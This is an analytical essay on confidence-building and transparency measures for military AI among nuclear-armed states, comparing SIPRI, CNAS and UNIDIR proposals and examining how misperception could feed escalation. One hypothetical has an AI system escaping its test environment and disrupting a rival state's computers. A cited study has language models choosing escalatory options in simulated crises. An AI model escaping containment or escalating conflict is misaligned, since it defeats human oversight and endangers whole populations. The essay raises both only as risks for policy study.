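# Confidence-Building Measures for AI Among Nuclear-Armed States

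## What confidence-building measures are and how the three categories arose

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps, usually voluntary and not legally binding, that states take to reduce uncertainty and mistrust without limiting their weapons. During the Cold War, governments applied them to troop movements, naval encounters and crisis communication. Since about 2020, researchers and diplomats have proposed them for artificial intelligence (AI), a loose term for software that does tasks that used to require human thought. Most proposals concern armed forces in general, but the stakes are highest among the nine nuclear-armed states, where a wrong guess about a rival's use of AI could feed an arms race or lead to the use of nuclear weapons in a crisis.

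The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of the nine nuclear-armed states as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Diplomats call them the P5. India, Pakistan and North Korea have also declared arsenals. Israel neither confirms nor denies having one, but outside analysts generally count it as the ninth.

A nuclear arsenal needs nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn of attack, support decisions and transmit launch orders. NC3 includes early warning, the sensors and analysis that detect a possible incoming attack. A state also wants a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles and hide at sea commonly provide this. A state that doubts it could retaliate has a reason to build more weapons or,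 in a crisis, to fire first. Strategic stability is the condition in which no state has either incentive.

### What a CBM is, and what it is not

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) uses the standard United Nations definition of CBMs as "planned procedures" to prevent hostilities, avert escalation, reduce military tension and build trust between countries. Transparency measures are CBMs that disclose information, such as a strategy, a doctrine or notice of an exercise. Other CBMs, such as hotlines, work through contact between countries and disclose information only when used.

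*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes confidence-building measures from arms control. Under arms control, states agree to forgo researching, developing, producing, fielding or using certain weapons, or certain features or applications of weapons. A treaty that kept AI out of nuclear-armed submarines would be arms control, while a government that announced whether its submarines use AI, and for what, would be taking a confidence-building measure, since the announcement would leave the submarines unchanged.

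The line between CBMs and arms control is not always clear in practice. The political scientist Marie-France Desjardins, whose list CNAS adopts, counts four kinds of CBM: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations. The 1999 Vienna Document, a European agreement, set a limit of the fourth kind by restricting how many exercises involving more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state could hold within three years. It still fits the definition above, but only just, because it restricted what armies did with their tanks and not how many they had. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020) goes further and places CBMs inside a wider arms control toolbox, next to treaties, export controls and norms. The narrower usage suits nuclear-armed states better, because much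 of the appeal of a CBM to them is that they give up no capability.

Verification is a separate activity that checks whether a state is keeping its commitments. It can accompany a treaty or a CBM. For example, the European states that agreed to the Stockholm Document of 1986 made their CBMs verifiable. AI makes verification harder because, as CNAS points out, nobody can inspect a machine's programming from the outside.

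Technical safeguards change the system itself. For example, an air force might run two warning algorithms trained on different data, so that each checks the other. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe built-in switches that abort a mission or shut a system down. Such safeguards lower the chance of an accident whether or not other countries know about them. They reassure a rival only once the owner discloses them, and that disclosure is a transparency measure.

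Because CBMs are voluntary, states are more willing to agree to them but also more likely to abandon them. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), the framing paper for a UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) project, describes the usual failures, in which governments implement only the parts they like, act deceptively, or change course when domestic politics changes.

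### Where the three categories come from

*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* proposed the three categories that have shaped the subject. Vincent Boulanin, Lora Saalman, Petr Topychkanov, Fei Su and Moa Peldán Carlsson wrote the report at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which published it in June 2020 at the end of a two-year project. The team held regional workshops in Sweden on Euro-Atlantic relations, in China on East Asia and in Sri Lanka on South Asia, and then one in New York that brought the regions together. AI experts attended alongside scholars and practitioners of arms control and nuclear strategy.

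Participants and authors came from 19 countries and territories, including all nine nuclear-armed states except North Korea. The country studies cover all nine except Israel, which they omit because it has not declared itself nuclear-armed.

Boulanin and colleagues begin by separating the risks of AI in general, the risks of its military use, and the risks that arise when AI affects nuclear weapons. They then consider what states could do, and single out transparency because people hold mistaken ideas about what AI can do and because states have no tangible way to measure one another's progress in it, whereas missiles and aircraft at least have a size and a shape. Their example is an air-defence system. Unless the owner discloses it, an opponent cannot tell whether the system runs on hand-written rules or on an algorithm that machine learning produced from data.

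The three categories of transparency measure match the three levels of risk one for one. The table gives the full list.

| Level | Risks at that level | Transparency measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Machine learning behaves unpredictably; autonomous systems are unreliable; attackers can hack AI, poison its data or deceive it | Publish the national AI strategy and policy, or adopt one if none exists; publish government guidance on testing, verification and cybersecurity for AI |
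| Military AI | States misread each other's capabilities and intentions; war speeds up; human control over force erodes; non-state groups acquire the technology | Disclose strategies, policies and doctrines on how the armed forces intend to use AI, and not use it; appoint identifiable contact points for military AI policy; disclose general information on current and planned military AI research |
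| AI in nuclear weapons and deterrence | States lose confidence in their second strike; AI helps attackers breach nuclear systems or mislead leaders; a crisis escalates by accident, inadvertently or on purpose | Share how AI fits into nuclear modernisation plans and what procedures limit the risks, including how humans control AI in early warning; guarantee that launch decisions are not fully automated; give notice of harmless activity with AI systems that others could take for a threat, such as exercises, operational tests and peaceful exploration of the seabed |

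The measures fit the risks well in the lower two rows but only loosely in the first. Publishing a national strategy does nothing to make machine learning more predictable, but it is still useful because it shows other governments what a state wants from AI. Only the testing and cybersecurity guidance directly addresses the risks in that row. Both measures in the first category are also things a government publishes, even though Boulanin and colleagues hold that states alone are unlikely to be able to deal with the general risks of AI and that academia and the private sector have to take part.

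The levels are also connected, so the first row is more relevant to nuclear weapons than it looks. A flaw inherent in machine learning remains when a military builds the technique into a targeting aid or an early-warning system. Sound guidance on testing could therefore matter at all three levels, if the military follows it.

Transparency is one of four recommendations in the SIPRI report, and the three categories belong entirely to it. The other three are:

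- to raise awareness, so that all sides share a vocabulary and a sense of the danger;
- to work together on problems such as AI safety, and on uses of AI that benefit everyone;
- to discuss, and perhaps agree on, concrete limits to AI in nuclear forces.

States could take the four in sequence or in parallel. The report also recommends expert dialogue, scientific cooperation and contacts between armed forces. These are CBMs, but they fall outside the three categories because they do not work mainly by disclosure.

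Human control over nuclear launch appears both as a transparency measure and as a limit. A government that unilaterally guarantees that people will make the launch decision is being transparent about its policy. If the nuclear-armed states jointly banned fully automated launch systems, that would be arms control, and it would raise the question of how to verify compliance. Boulanin and colleagues expect that inspectors would need to read the command system's code, and that no nuclear-armed state is likely to let them. A ban might have to do without a verification protocol, as the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 does. Participants in the workshops generally thought a new arms control instrument would be premature.

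That judgement explains much of the emphasis on transparency. Law has the greatest authority, but negotiations take years and may produce only weak terms that every state can accept. Unilateral steps are quick but easy to reverse. Boulanin and colleagues regard CBMs agreed between two or more states as a useful compromise at a time when the treaties between Washington and Moscow were falling apart. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) still describes global talks on military AI as deadlocked, and it also turns to CBMs.

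### Other ways of sorting the same measures

Seven months after the SIPRI report, CNAS published a longer list and grouped the measures differently. The first group contains broad measures for starting discussions: promoting norms, Track 2 talks (between outside experts only), dialogue between armed forces, and a code of conduct.

The second group addresses the technical limits of AI. Four of its measures concern safety: public statements on the importance of testing, openness about testing procedures, international testing standards, and shared civilian research. Three more concern encounters between autonomous vehicles and a rival's forces in contested areas. States could agree on rules for these encounters, mark vehicles to show how autonomous they are, or keep them out of certain zones.

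The last category covers particular missions, in this case nuclear operations. Its two measures are strict human control over launch decisions and a ban on uncrewed submarines, bombers and other recoverable platforms that carry nuclear weapons. The ban is hard to distinguish from arms control. Horowitz and Scharre defend including it on the grounds that, to their knowledge, no state had deployed such a platform, so a state would be promising to avoid a dangerous use and could reverse the promise later.

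The two schemes differ most clearly on testing. SIPRI's measure is general guidance on AI, which a civilian agency could write. CNAS's measure is a description of how the armed forces test their own systems. This is more informative to a rival but also more sensitive for the state that publishes it, because good testing methods could help an adversary field AI weapons that work. CNAS weighs a drawback of this kind against nearly every measure it lists, whereas SIPRI's list does not include such drawbacks.

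UNIDIR addressed a wider audience, all UN member states, and a wider subject, AI in international security generally. Puscas divides CBMs into actions for states to take, which are either transparency or cooperation measures, and actions for them to avoid, which she calls constraint measures. The scheme draws on agreements about cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons. It classifies some familiar measures differently than SIPRI does. For example, SIPRI treats a contact point as a transparency measure, while UNIDIR treats it as a cooperation measure. UNIDIR's classification is better, since a name and a telephone number reveal almost nothing by themselves.

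UNIDIR also divides the risks into two groups, where SIPRI has three levels. *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) separates the risks of the technology (safety, cybersecurity and human-machine interaction) from the risks to global security (miscalculation, escalation and proliferation). Nuclear weapons appear as one example under escalation. The final report offers ten ideas for CBMs, from national AI strategies to a UN expert group. None of them names nuclear weapons, although an item on high-risk domains could cover them. When UNIDIR presented the ideas to a diverse group of member states in May 2024, several delegates wanted help for countries that lag in AI, and some worried that discussing CBMs would overstate the dangers and neglect the benefits. These concerns are reasonable for the UN membership as a whole, but they are quite different from those of a nuclear planner.

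Others would organise the work around an existing agreement. Miotto, in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states inside and outside Europe should adapt the 2011 version to military AI. The advantage is that armed forces already know its procedures.

For the nine nuclear-armed states, the SIPRI scheme is the most useful of these because it sorts information by how close it lies to the arsenal, which is a fair guide to how reluctant a government will be to share it. Many ministries are glad to publish a national AI strategy, but the role of AI in early warning is among a state's most closely held secrets. The scheme also covers non-nuclear uses of AI, which matter because, as Boulanin and colleagues stress, investment in AI with no nuclear purpose can make another state doubt its own second-strike capability.

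### Cases that cross the boundaries

AI in missile defence is the first case that is hard to categorise. If a state uses machine learning to guide its interceptors, they fall into the military category because they carry no nuclear warhead and belong to the ordinary armed forces. But a rival with a small missile force will see them as a threat to its ability to retaliate, which is a nuclear matter. Boulanin and colleagues list ballistic missile defence among the non-nuclear strategic weapons relevant to their subject, and their third category can include interceptors because it covers deterrence as well as weapons. The measures in that category fit interceptors less well. A government could describe the AI in its nuclear modernisation plan and guarantee that humans decide on launch without mentioning missile defence. The rival would instead need to see a military doctrine on how the interceptors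 use AI.

Submarine tracking is a harder case. An underwater drone that uses AI to pick out the sound of a submarine may carry no weapon, yet if it finds missile submarines it weakens another state's second-strike capability. The third category includes a measure that seems to fit, which is notice of peaceful seabed exploration. Such notice works if the drone is mapping the seabed and the other side wrongly suspects it of hunting submarines. If the drone is hunting submarines, an honest notice would confirm the suspicion, so transparency has little to offer. A limit might help, such as an agreement to keep autonomous surveillance craft out of certain waters or to restrict how long they operate there. Boulanin and colleagues discuss such limits under the heading of arms control.

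The drone could also belong to a state without nuclear weapons. The SIPRI report includes a scenario in which a non-nuclear Western state deploys an underwater sensing system near Russian waters. A disclosure scheme limited to nuclear-armed states would leave out anything such a state might disclose.

If a system under test at a private AI company accidentally escaped its test environment and disrupted computers in a rival nuclear-armed state, the incident would seem to fall under the first category, AI in general. But the two measures in that category, a strategy and a testing guide, would not help the rival determine whether it was facing an accident or an attack. The military contact point in the second category might help if the official who answered knew what the company had done, but nothing in the scheme ensures this. Other proposals come closer to addressing such a case. Puscas suggests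 a mechanism or database for reporting AI incidents, and states at the UNIDIR workshop raised the idea of signalling when a system behaves unexpectedly. Persi Paoli and colleagues sort CBMs by the parties involved, with separate categories for dealings between governments and industry and for exchanges among scientists.

AI companies have also taken an interest in confidence-building measures. OpenAI staff co-wrote *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop on the subject. SIPRI has since changed how it divides the field. Its 2025 yearbook covers the governance of military AI in one part of a chapter and the risks that civilian AI poses to international peace in other parts.

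The last difficulty is Israel, whose policy is to neither confirm nor deny that it has nuclear weapons. It could publish an AI strategy and a military AI doctrine, as other states can. But every measure in the third category, except the notice of harmless activity, requires a government to admit that it has nuclear weapons. Israel could not explain how AI fits into its nuclear plans, or promise that a human will decide on a launch, without giving up its policy.

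## How misperception about AI could raise the risk of nuclear war

The case for transparency between nuclear-armed states rests on the risk of misperception, meaning a false belief about another state's capabilities or intentions, and it holds even if no state lets a computer launch missiles. Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, dismisses machine launch altogether, arguing that no leader would hand over the most important decision of their life. It attributes the danger to arms races, miscalculation and haste among people.

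The argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders cannot easily observe a state's military AI.
2. Rivals fill the gap with guesses, and the guesses are often pessimistic.
3. The guesses change how states arm themselves in peacetime, or how they act in a crisis.
4. Disclosure can correct the guesses.

All four are open to objection, and the last is the most doubtful.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

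Boulanin and colleagues use the example of an air-defence system, which looks the same from outside whether it runs on hand-written rules or a trained model. Engineers can list the conditions under which a rule-based system will fire, but a trained model follows patterns that its own engineers may be unable to state. A rival that does not know which kind it faces therefore cannot predict how the system would treat a stray aircraft or how well it would stop an attack. Boulanin and colleagues also point out that a remotely piloted drone looks like an autonomous one, and that a radar operator may not be able to tell whether an approaching drone carries sensors or weapons.

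According to AI Frontiers, analysts can estimate a rival's data-centre capacity but not how useful it would be in battle. A state can also replace its software without moving any launchers.

However, a patient reader can learn a good deal from open sources. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) surveyed technical, media and industry reports and found signs of AI in the guidance of China's DF-26 missile, the production of India's Agni missiles and the maintenance of American B-52 bombers. These reports gave a more even picture of the three countries than their official statements did.

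The survey narrows the first premise but does not refute it. A rival can use a list of functions to infer where AI probably is, but not how well it works or how far commanders would rely on it in a war. Government policy might indicate how far they would rely on it, but policy remained opaque and changeable in all three countries. For example, Saalman noticed that references to lessons from nuclear disarmament were disappearing from India's official AI webpages.

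### Why the guesses tend to be pessimistic

Military planners have an incentive to err towards overestimating a rival, because an overestimate wastes money but an underestimate could lose a war. In the 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in bombers and then in missiles. AI Frontiers counts these imaginary gaps among the causes of the Cuban Missile Crisis. American satellite photographs eventually disproved the missile gap, but they could not disprove an imagined gap in algorithms.

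Pessimism of this kind feeds the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1951. In this dilemma, steps that one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe. The second state responds, and both may end up worse off although neither wanted a conflict. Robert Jervis, who developed the idea in the 1970s, argued that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI fits the second condition well, because the same image-recognition software can guard a harbour or pick targets.

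States already make such mistakes about hardware. In *Is It a Nuke?*, Acton finds that throughout the nuclear age states have often been uncertain or wrong about whether a rival's unlaunched weapon was nuclear. He thinks these errors may be more dangerous than confusion about a missile in flight, partly because they can last much longer, giving states time to act on them.

Some analysts are less pessimistic. Saalman cites the argument, from a 2018 report by Tsinghua University in Beijing, that better reconnaissance could calm relations between countries that distrust each other by giving leaders more credible information. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the CNAS report on confidence-building, makes a broader objection in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He observes that most warnings about AI and nuclear weapons assume that states respond badly to uncertainty,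 when they might equally respond with caution.

Planners' estimates are secret, so there is no systematic evidence on which response is more common among them. Published analysis offers an example of how outsiders treat silence. Under a rule known as dual phenomenology, the United States requires two physically different kinds of sensor, in practice satellites and radar, to confirm a missile attack before it retaliates. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) concludes that China probably lacks this rule, even though it has built both kinds of sensor. The evidence is indirect and includes Chinese research on using machine learning to merge data from many sensors into one verdict, and how little public discussion there is of political safeguards.

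Richter and Tom may be right, though they concede that no outsider can be highly confident. But Chinese journals would look much the same if the rule existed but was kept secret. An American planner who read the article would have some reason to assume the worse case.

### In peacetime: more weapons and faster launch

Suppose a country has a handful of missile submarines and a rival announces a fleet of AI-equipped underwater drones. The rival may want the drones to find mines, but the first country cannot tell, so its planners assume that some of the submarines would not survive a surprise attack. According to Boulanin and colleagues, such a state could race the rival in AI, build more nuclear weapons, drop a promise not to use them first, put them on higher alert, or automate its retaliation. The rival then sees the new warheads or the higher alert, but not the fear behind them, and responds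 in turn. This can happen even if the drones do not work or have not yet been built.

The most dangerous of the likely responses is launch on warning, a posture in which leaders may fire their missiles while the enemy's are still in flight. It protects weapons that might not survive an attack, but leaders have to trust their early-warning system. According to AI Frontiers, leaders traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to decide, but manoeuvring hypersonic weapons cut that to under 10 because they evade sensors for longer.

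A short deadline also makes AI more attractive. According to China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, as China develops early warning towards such a posture, it has more reason to use AI to process the data. A state that fears a rival's AI could thus end up installing its own where an error would do the most harm. Horowitz proposes more generally that the less confidence a state has in its second-strike capability, the more likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways.

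Rivals may also misjudge which error a state fears. An early-warning system can produce a false positive, reporting an attack that is not happening, or a false negative, missing one that is. American analysts have worried mostly about false positives. *Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman, 2018), a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings on AI and autonomy, called the capabilities they described "relatively conservative" and found that most improved existing platforms. According to Richter and Tom's summary of the review, the writers worried mainly about false negatives.

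If engineers set a detector to respond to fainter signals, it will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. A country with a small arsenal has some reason to accept more false alarms, since one undetected strike might leave it unable to retaliate. An American who assumes that China shares the American worry about false alarms would therefore expect Chinese early-warning systems to raise alarms less readily than their designers may intend.

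This evidence is limited because engineers who write about detection will naturally write about missed detections, and they do not set nuclear policy. Chinese military writers also know about false alarms. In 2021, one cited the 1980 and 1983 incidents in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, to argue against automated retaliation.

Fear of advanced conventional technology does seem to have led to some changes in posture. In a June 2025 SIPRI study of military AI and nuclear escalation, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer judge that worry about American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous, probably contributed to China's nuclear build-up. They also note that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use. Russia was responding at least partly to experience, since Ukraine has used AI-enabled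 drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar.

AI may be only a small part of what these governments fear. Participants in SIPRI's workshops doubted that insecurity about AI alone would lead a state to raise its alert level. Horowitz adds that armed forces test their systems strictly and that leaders dislike limiting their own options. Misperception about AI could still raise the risk of nuclear war by adding to other fears. But the smaller AI's share of those fears, the less transparency about it will help. If Chinese planners mainly fear American missile defences and precision missiles, better information about the software will remove only part of their fear.

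### In a crisis: speed and misread signals

In a crisis, governments have less time to discover their mistakes. The typical danger is inadvertent escalation, in which one side takes a step that it considers limited but the other sees as crossing a line. The 2025 SIPRI study, a conceptual paper rather than an experiment, describes specific ways that AI outside the nuclear forces could contribute to this.

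Decision-support systems are software that describes a situation, predicts what will happen or recommends a response. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that even software that only arranges information can push a commander towards an escalatory conclusion through its layout and wording. Decision-support systems are good at calculating where a missile will land but poor at inferring what a foreign leader intends. Officers short of time may accept the output anyway, a habit psychologists call automation bias. People therefore remain in charge but lose the conditions they need to exercise judgement.

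The other mechanism concerns conventional weapons and sensors that could find or destroy nuclear forces. Many states use the same equipment for conventional and nuclear missions. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both kinds of attack. If an enemy used AI in a cyberattack on such a satellite to gain an advantage in a conventional war, Washington might conclude that the enemy was blinding it before a nuclear strike. The attacker's ignorance of how the United States uses its satellites would matter as much as Washington's ignorance of the attacker's aims.

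Recent crises suggest that escalation is harder to trigger than this account implies. India and Pakistan bombed each other's territory in February 2019, reportedly without changing the alert status of their nuclear weapons. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that India struck infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan, and Pakistan did not retaliate with nuclear weapons. These cases show restraint under severe pressure, but they are weaker evidence about Russia and the United States, which keep weapons ready to launch within minutes.

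AI might also slow a crisis down. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that early-warning systems which recognise patterns faster could give leaders more time to decide, but warns of false alarms. A false alarm has already come close to causing a nuclear war. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, showed five missiles approaching from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov and his team could not establish whether the warning was real, but Petrov reported it as a false alarm because he knew the system's limitations and thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles.

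Horowitz fears that a future officer in Petrov's position, used to a more impressive machine, would be less inclined to doubt it. At SIPRI's workshop, one Russian expert said that such incidents "happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert therefore cross-check several systems. Other participants doubted that poorer or more frightened states would take the same care.

Petrov's judgement rested partly on his belief that a real American attack would be massive. A state that is open about its doctrine can give the other side's officers beliefs of this kind to weigh against a machine's report, although no American disclosure would have fixed the technical fault in Oko.

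### Murmansk and the captured drone

A participant in SIPRI's workshops devised a scenario, set near the major Russian naval base of Murmansk, in which a lost machine puts two nuclear powers on alert. The first two columns of the table follow the account by Boulanin and colleagues. The third column, which is not part of the scenario, lists the disclosure that could have helped at each step.

| What happens | What the side that has to react does not know | What disclosure could have helped |
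|---|---|---|
| A Western state without nuclear weapons loses control of an underwater sensing drone meant to stay just outside Russian waters, and does not tell the United States | Washington does not know that the drone is missing | An immediate report to both Washington and Moscow |
| Russian sensors detect an unknown object | Moscow does not know whether it is a submarine, an autonomous torpedo or something harmless | Earlier notice that the state operates unarmed sensing drones in the area |
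| Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert | Washington does not know why | A Russian explanation of the alert |
| The United States detects the alert and raises its own | Moscow does not know whether the American alert is a reaction or part of an attack | An American statement that it is responding to the Russian alert and has no vessel of its own there |

A report that the drone is missing would help most, since it could stop the sequence at the start. But it would require a party that is not a nuclear-armed state to admit an embarrassing accident quickly. A published AI strategy would make almost no difference. Knowing how the drone's software worked would not help much either, except perhaps to establish that the drone could wander by mistake.

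Even a prompt, honest explanation might not satisfy Moscow. Hersman, Younis and colleagues explain that surveillance can provoke a state that cannot tell general observation from preparation for a strike on its nuclear forces. A sensing drone near Murmansk could be doing either, and being told that it is only a sensor would do little to reassure a navy that hides missile submarines nearby.

The scenario is weak evidence. Boulanin and colleagues call it a remote possibility, and it ends with both countries on alert, well short of nuclear use. In a real incident in December 2016, China seized an American underwater drone and returned it after about a week, and relations between the two countries did not deteriorate significantly. An American workshop participant concluded that uncrewed vehicles make minor clashes more likely without making escalation more likely, because losing a machine does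 a government much less political damage than losing a crew.

That is a fair reading of the 2016 case, but conditions then were unusually favourable. China had the drone and could examine it, and the United States acknowledged that it was American. In the Murmansk scenario, Russia has an unexplained object in the water and does not know whom to ask about it. The comparison suggests that identification matters more than whether a vehicle is autonomous, and that governments can tolerate a surprising amount of provocation from machines once they have identified them.

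### False beliefs and real dangers

Disclosure may fail because the other side does not believe it, sometimes with good reason. Hoover Institution (2026) notes that attackers disguise their preparations as exercises, as Russia did before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI's list of measures includes giving notice of exercises, which a state planning an attack could use as cover. A disclosure might be credible because making it falsely would hurt the liar, or because the other side can verify it, but how to make disclosures credible is a separate problem. The argument for transparency requires only that some disclosures, from some governments, make a rival's beliefs more accurate.

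That may still not make anyone safer, because some frightening beliefs are true, as in the earlier case of a drone that is hunting submarines. Some analysts fear that swarms of cheap autonomous vehicles will make missile submarines useless by making them detectable anywhere in the oceans. According to Boulanin and colleagues, naval warfare experts view this with "extreme scepticism", since seawater muffles and distorts the signals that sensors need. But autonomous vehicles could plausibly monitor the narrow passages that submarines must cross to reach open water. China, France, India and the United Kingdom have few missile submarines, and some of their routes would be easy to monitor. Full disclosure by a rival would reassure such a state that its submarines could hide in the open ocean, but would also confirm its fear that they could be detected on the way there.

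The effect of an honest disclosure therefore depends on what the rival believed beforehand and on what is true:

| Situation | Example | Likely effect of honest disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The rival overrates a capability | It thinks drones can track submarines across a whole ocean | Reassures the rival, if it believes the disclosure |
| The rival's fear is correct | Drones can detect its submarines at a strait they have to cross | Confirms the fear |
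| The rival underrates a capability | It thinks its mobile missile launchers are safe, although drones can follow them | Creates a new fear |
| The owner's own system is unreliable | An early-warning model fails on signals unlike its training data | Leaves the fault in place, and may show an attacker how to exploit it |

The third row complicates the usual argument for openness, that misperception is dangerous. A mistaken belief that its weapons are safe keeps a state calm while it lasts, and correcting that belief could start the arms race that transparency was supposed to prevent. The state might still be better off knowing, since it could protect its launchers before a crisis instead of discovering the problem during one.

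The last row covers dangers from the technology itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) stresses that some of these are inherent in machine learning. No state has data from real nuclear attacks with which to train a warning system, so engineers have to use simulations, which may not resemble reality. Chernavskikh and Palayer also cite a 2024 experiment in which language models, placed in fictional crises, often chose more escalatory options than human participants did. Most remedies for such faults are safeguards, such as testing and operator training, that work whether or not a rival knows about them.

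How well founded these fears are also varies from state to state. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied nuclear arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, even against AI-enabled weapons, while smaller ones such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. If so, Russian and American fears of a disarming strike are largely misplaced, and honest information could do much to relieve them. Smaller nuclear powers have more reason to be afraid and, by Horowitz's rule, are also the most likely to take risks with AI. They would benefit more from submarines and launchers that are harder to find, or from limits on the systems that search for them, than from honest information about how well those systems work.

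## AI-specific measures: national strategies and published testing guidance

The first category of measures is a national AI strategy and guidance on testing, verifying and securing AI. A government can adopt both without revealing anything about its armed forces. A rival could not learn from either document whether software helps to interpret radar signals before a nuclear launch. Foreign analysts can still use the strategy to correct their guesses, mainly about what the state wants, and the guidance to correct their guesses about how well its systems are likely to work.

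### What a rival can learn

A national AI strategy sets goals for the technology, names the ministries in charge and usually promises money. If satellites show a country building enormous data centres, a rival's planners might assume they are for the armed forces. A strategy that assigns the computing power to factories and hospitals gives the planners another explanation to weigh, though the army could still use the data centres later. Strategies are a weaker guide to capability, because targets for chips or trained engineers indicate what a state could build in five years if the plan succeeds, which may be very different from what it has now.

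Published guidance on testing and verification (checking that software meets its specification) gives a rival evidence about how reliable a state's AI systems are. A rival that reads thorough guidance, with tests for poisoned data and unfamiliar inputs, has less reason to fear an accident but more reason to fear that the other side's weapons would work. Both inferences assume that the armed forces follow civilian guidance, and outsiders rarely know whether they do.

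CNAS worried that sharing good testing methods could help an adversary field better weapons. Shoker and colleagues partly answer this concern by distinguishing research on a model's performance from research on its safety. The two are largely separate, so a developer can share its safety research and keep its performance research private. For example, it can publish its work on making models refuse to explain how to build a nuclear bomb without making anyone's model better at physics. Research on hacking can't be separated this way, because a test of how dangerous a model is also measures how useful it would be to an attacker.

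### What the nine states have published

In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues found that all the nuclear-armed states they surveyed had made AI a priority, but that some had explained their plans much more fully than others. The table lists the 2020 findings alongside later national strategies. Governments often revise these documents, so some of the seven states listed below China may have issued newer versions.

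| State | National strategy or plan | Military use and safety testing | SIPRI's finding in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Covers both | By far the most developed public vision |
| China | "AI+" Opinions, August 2025; 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Military use in the Five-Year Plan only; risk monitoring in both | Clear military aims, with the United States as the benchmark |
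| Russia | National AI strategy to 2030, revised February 2024 | Mainly civilian; calls for "trusted" AI | Clear military aims, with the United States as the benchmark |
| France | National AI strategy, third phase, February 2025 | Defence was a priority in the 2018 version; a national institute evaluates AI | Great ambitions, but military plans only beginning |
| United Kingdom | AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | Mainly economic; supports the state's AI safety institute | Great ambitions, but military plans only beginning |
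| India | IndiaAI Mission, March 2024 | Civilian; includes work on safe and trusted AI | Early stage, with civilian uses first |
| Pakistan | National AI Policy, July 2025 | Mainly civilian; plans supervised trials of new systems | General goals only |
| Israel | Policy on AI regulation and ethics, December 2023 | Civilian; favours rules that match the level of risk | Not surveyed |
| North Korea | None known | None known | Little public information; some interest in cyberwarfare and deepfakes |

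The main change since 2020 is that more states publish substantial AI strategies or policies. Pakistan, which had only scattered initiatives then, now has a policy approved by its cabinet. But most of these documents are about economic growth, and governments tend to put their military plans in separate defence papers. A strategy that does not mention the armed forces is therefore not evidence that they have no interest in AI.

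### An American strategy and a Chinese one

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 and called it a "roadmap to win the race" for global dominance in AI. The government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still presents it as the national strategy.

A Chinese or Russian analyst would find more specific causes for alarm in the body of the plan, reproduced in the AGORA policy database as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House wants the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively" so that the United States keeps its military preeminence. It tells the Department of Defense to list tasks that AI could automate, including operational ones, and to permanently automate those where the switch succeeds. It also wants agreements that would give the military priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency, and tighter controls to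 keep advanced chips from adversaries.

A less conspicuous instruction, which may matter more, requires the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how far American, competing and hostile security establishments have adopted AI, and to adjust their own adoption accordingly. This is sensible for one country, but if its rivals do the same, each will set its pace by its estimate of the others, and all of them will speed up if one overestimates its rivals' progress.

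The White House concedes in the same plan that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence. This could give some comfort to an analyst who feared that Washington was about to entrust military decisions to language models. The plan also backs research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack, but the stated purpose is to let the United States make full use of AI in high-stakes national security work. The concession is therefore more reassuring about the next few years than about the long run. The plan does not address nuclear command and control.

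China's cabinet, the State Council, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the "AI+" Opinions. The document covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, governance and global cooperation, and sets targets of more than 70% penetration for smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The State Council calls AI "an international public good", wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing it, and promises to help poorer countries. It also orders systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks and responding to emergencies, and lists opaque models and hallucinations among the dangers.

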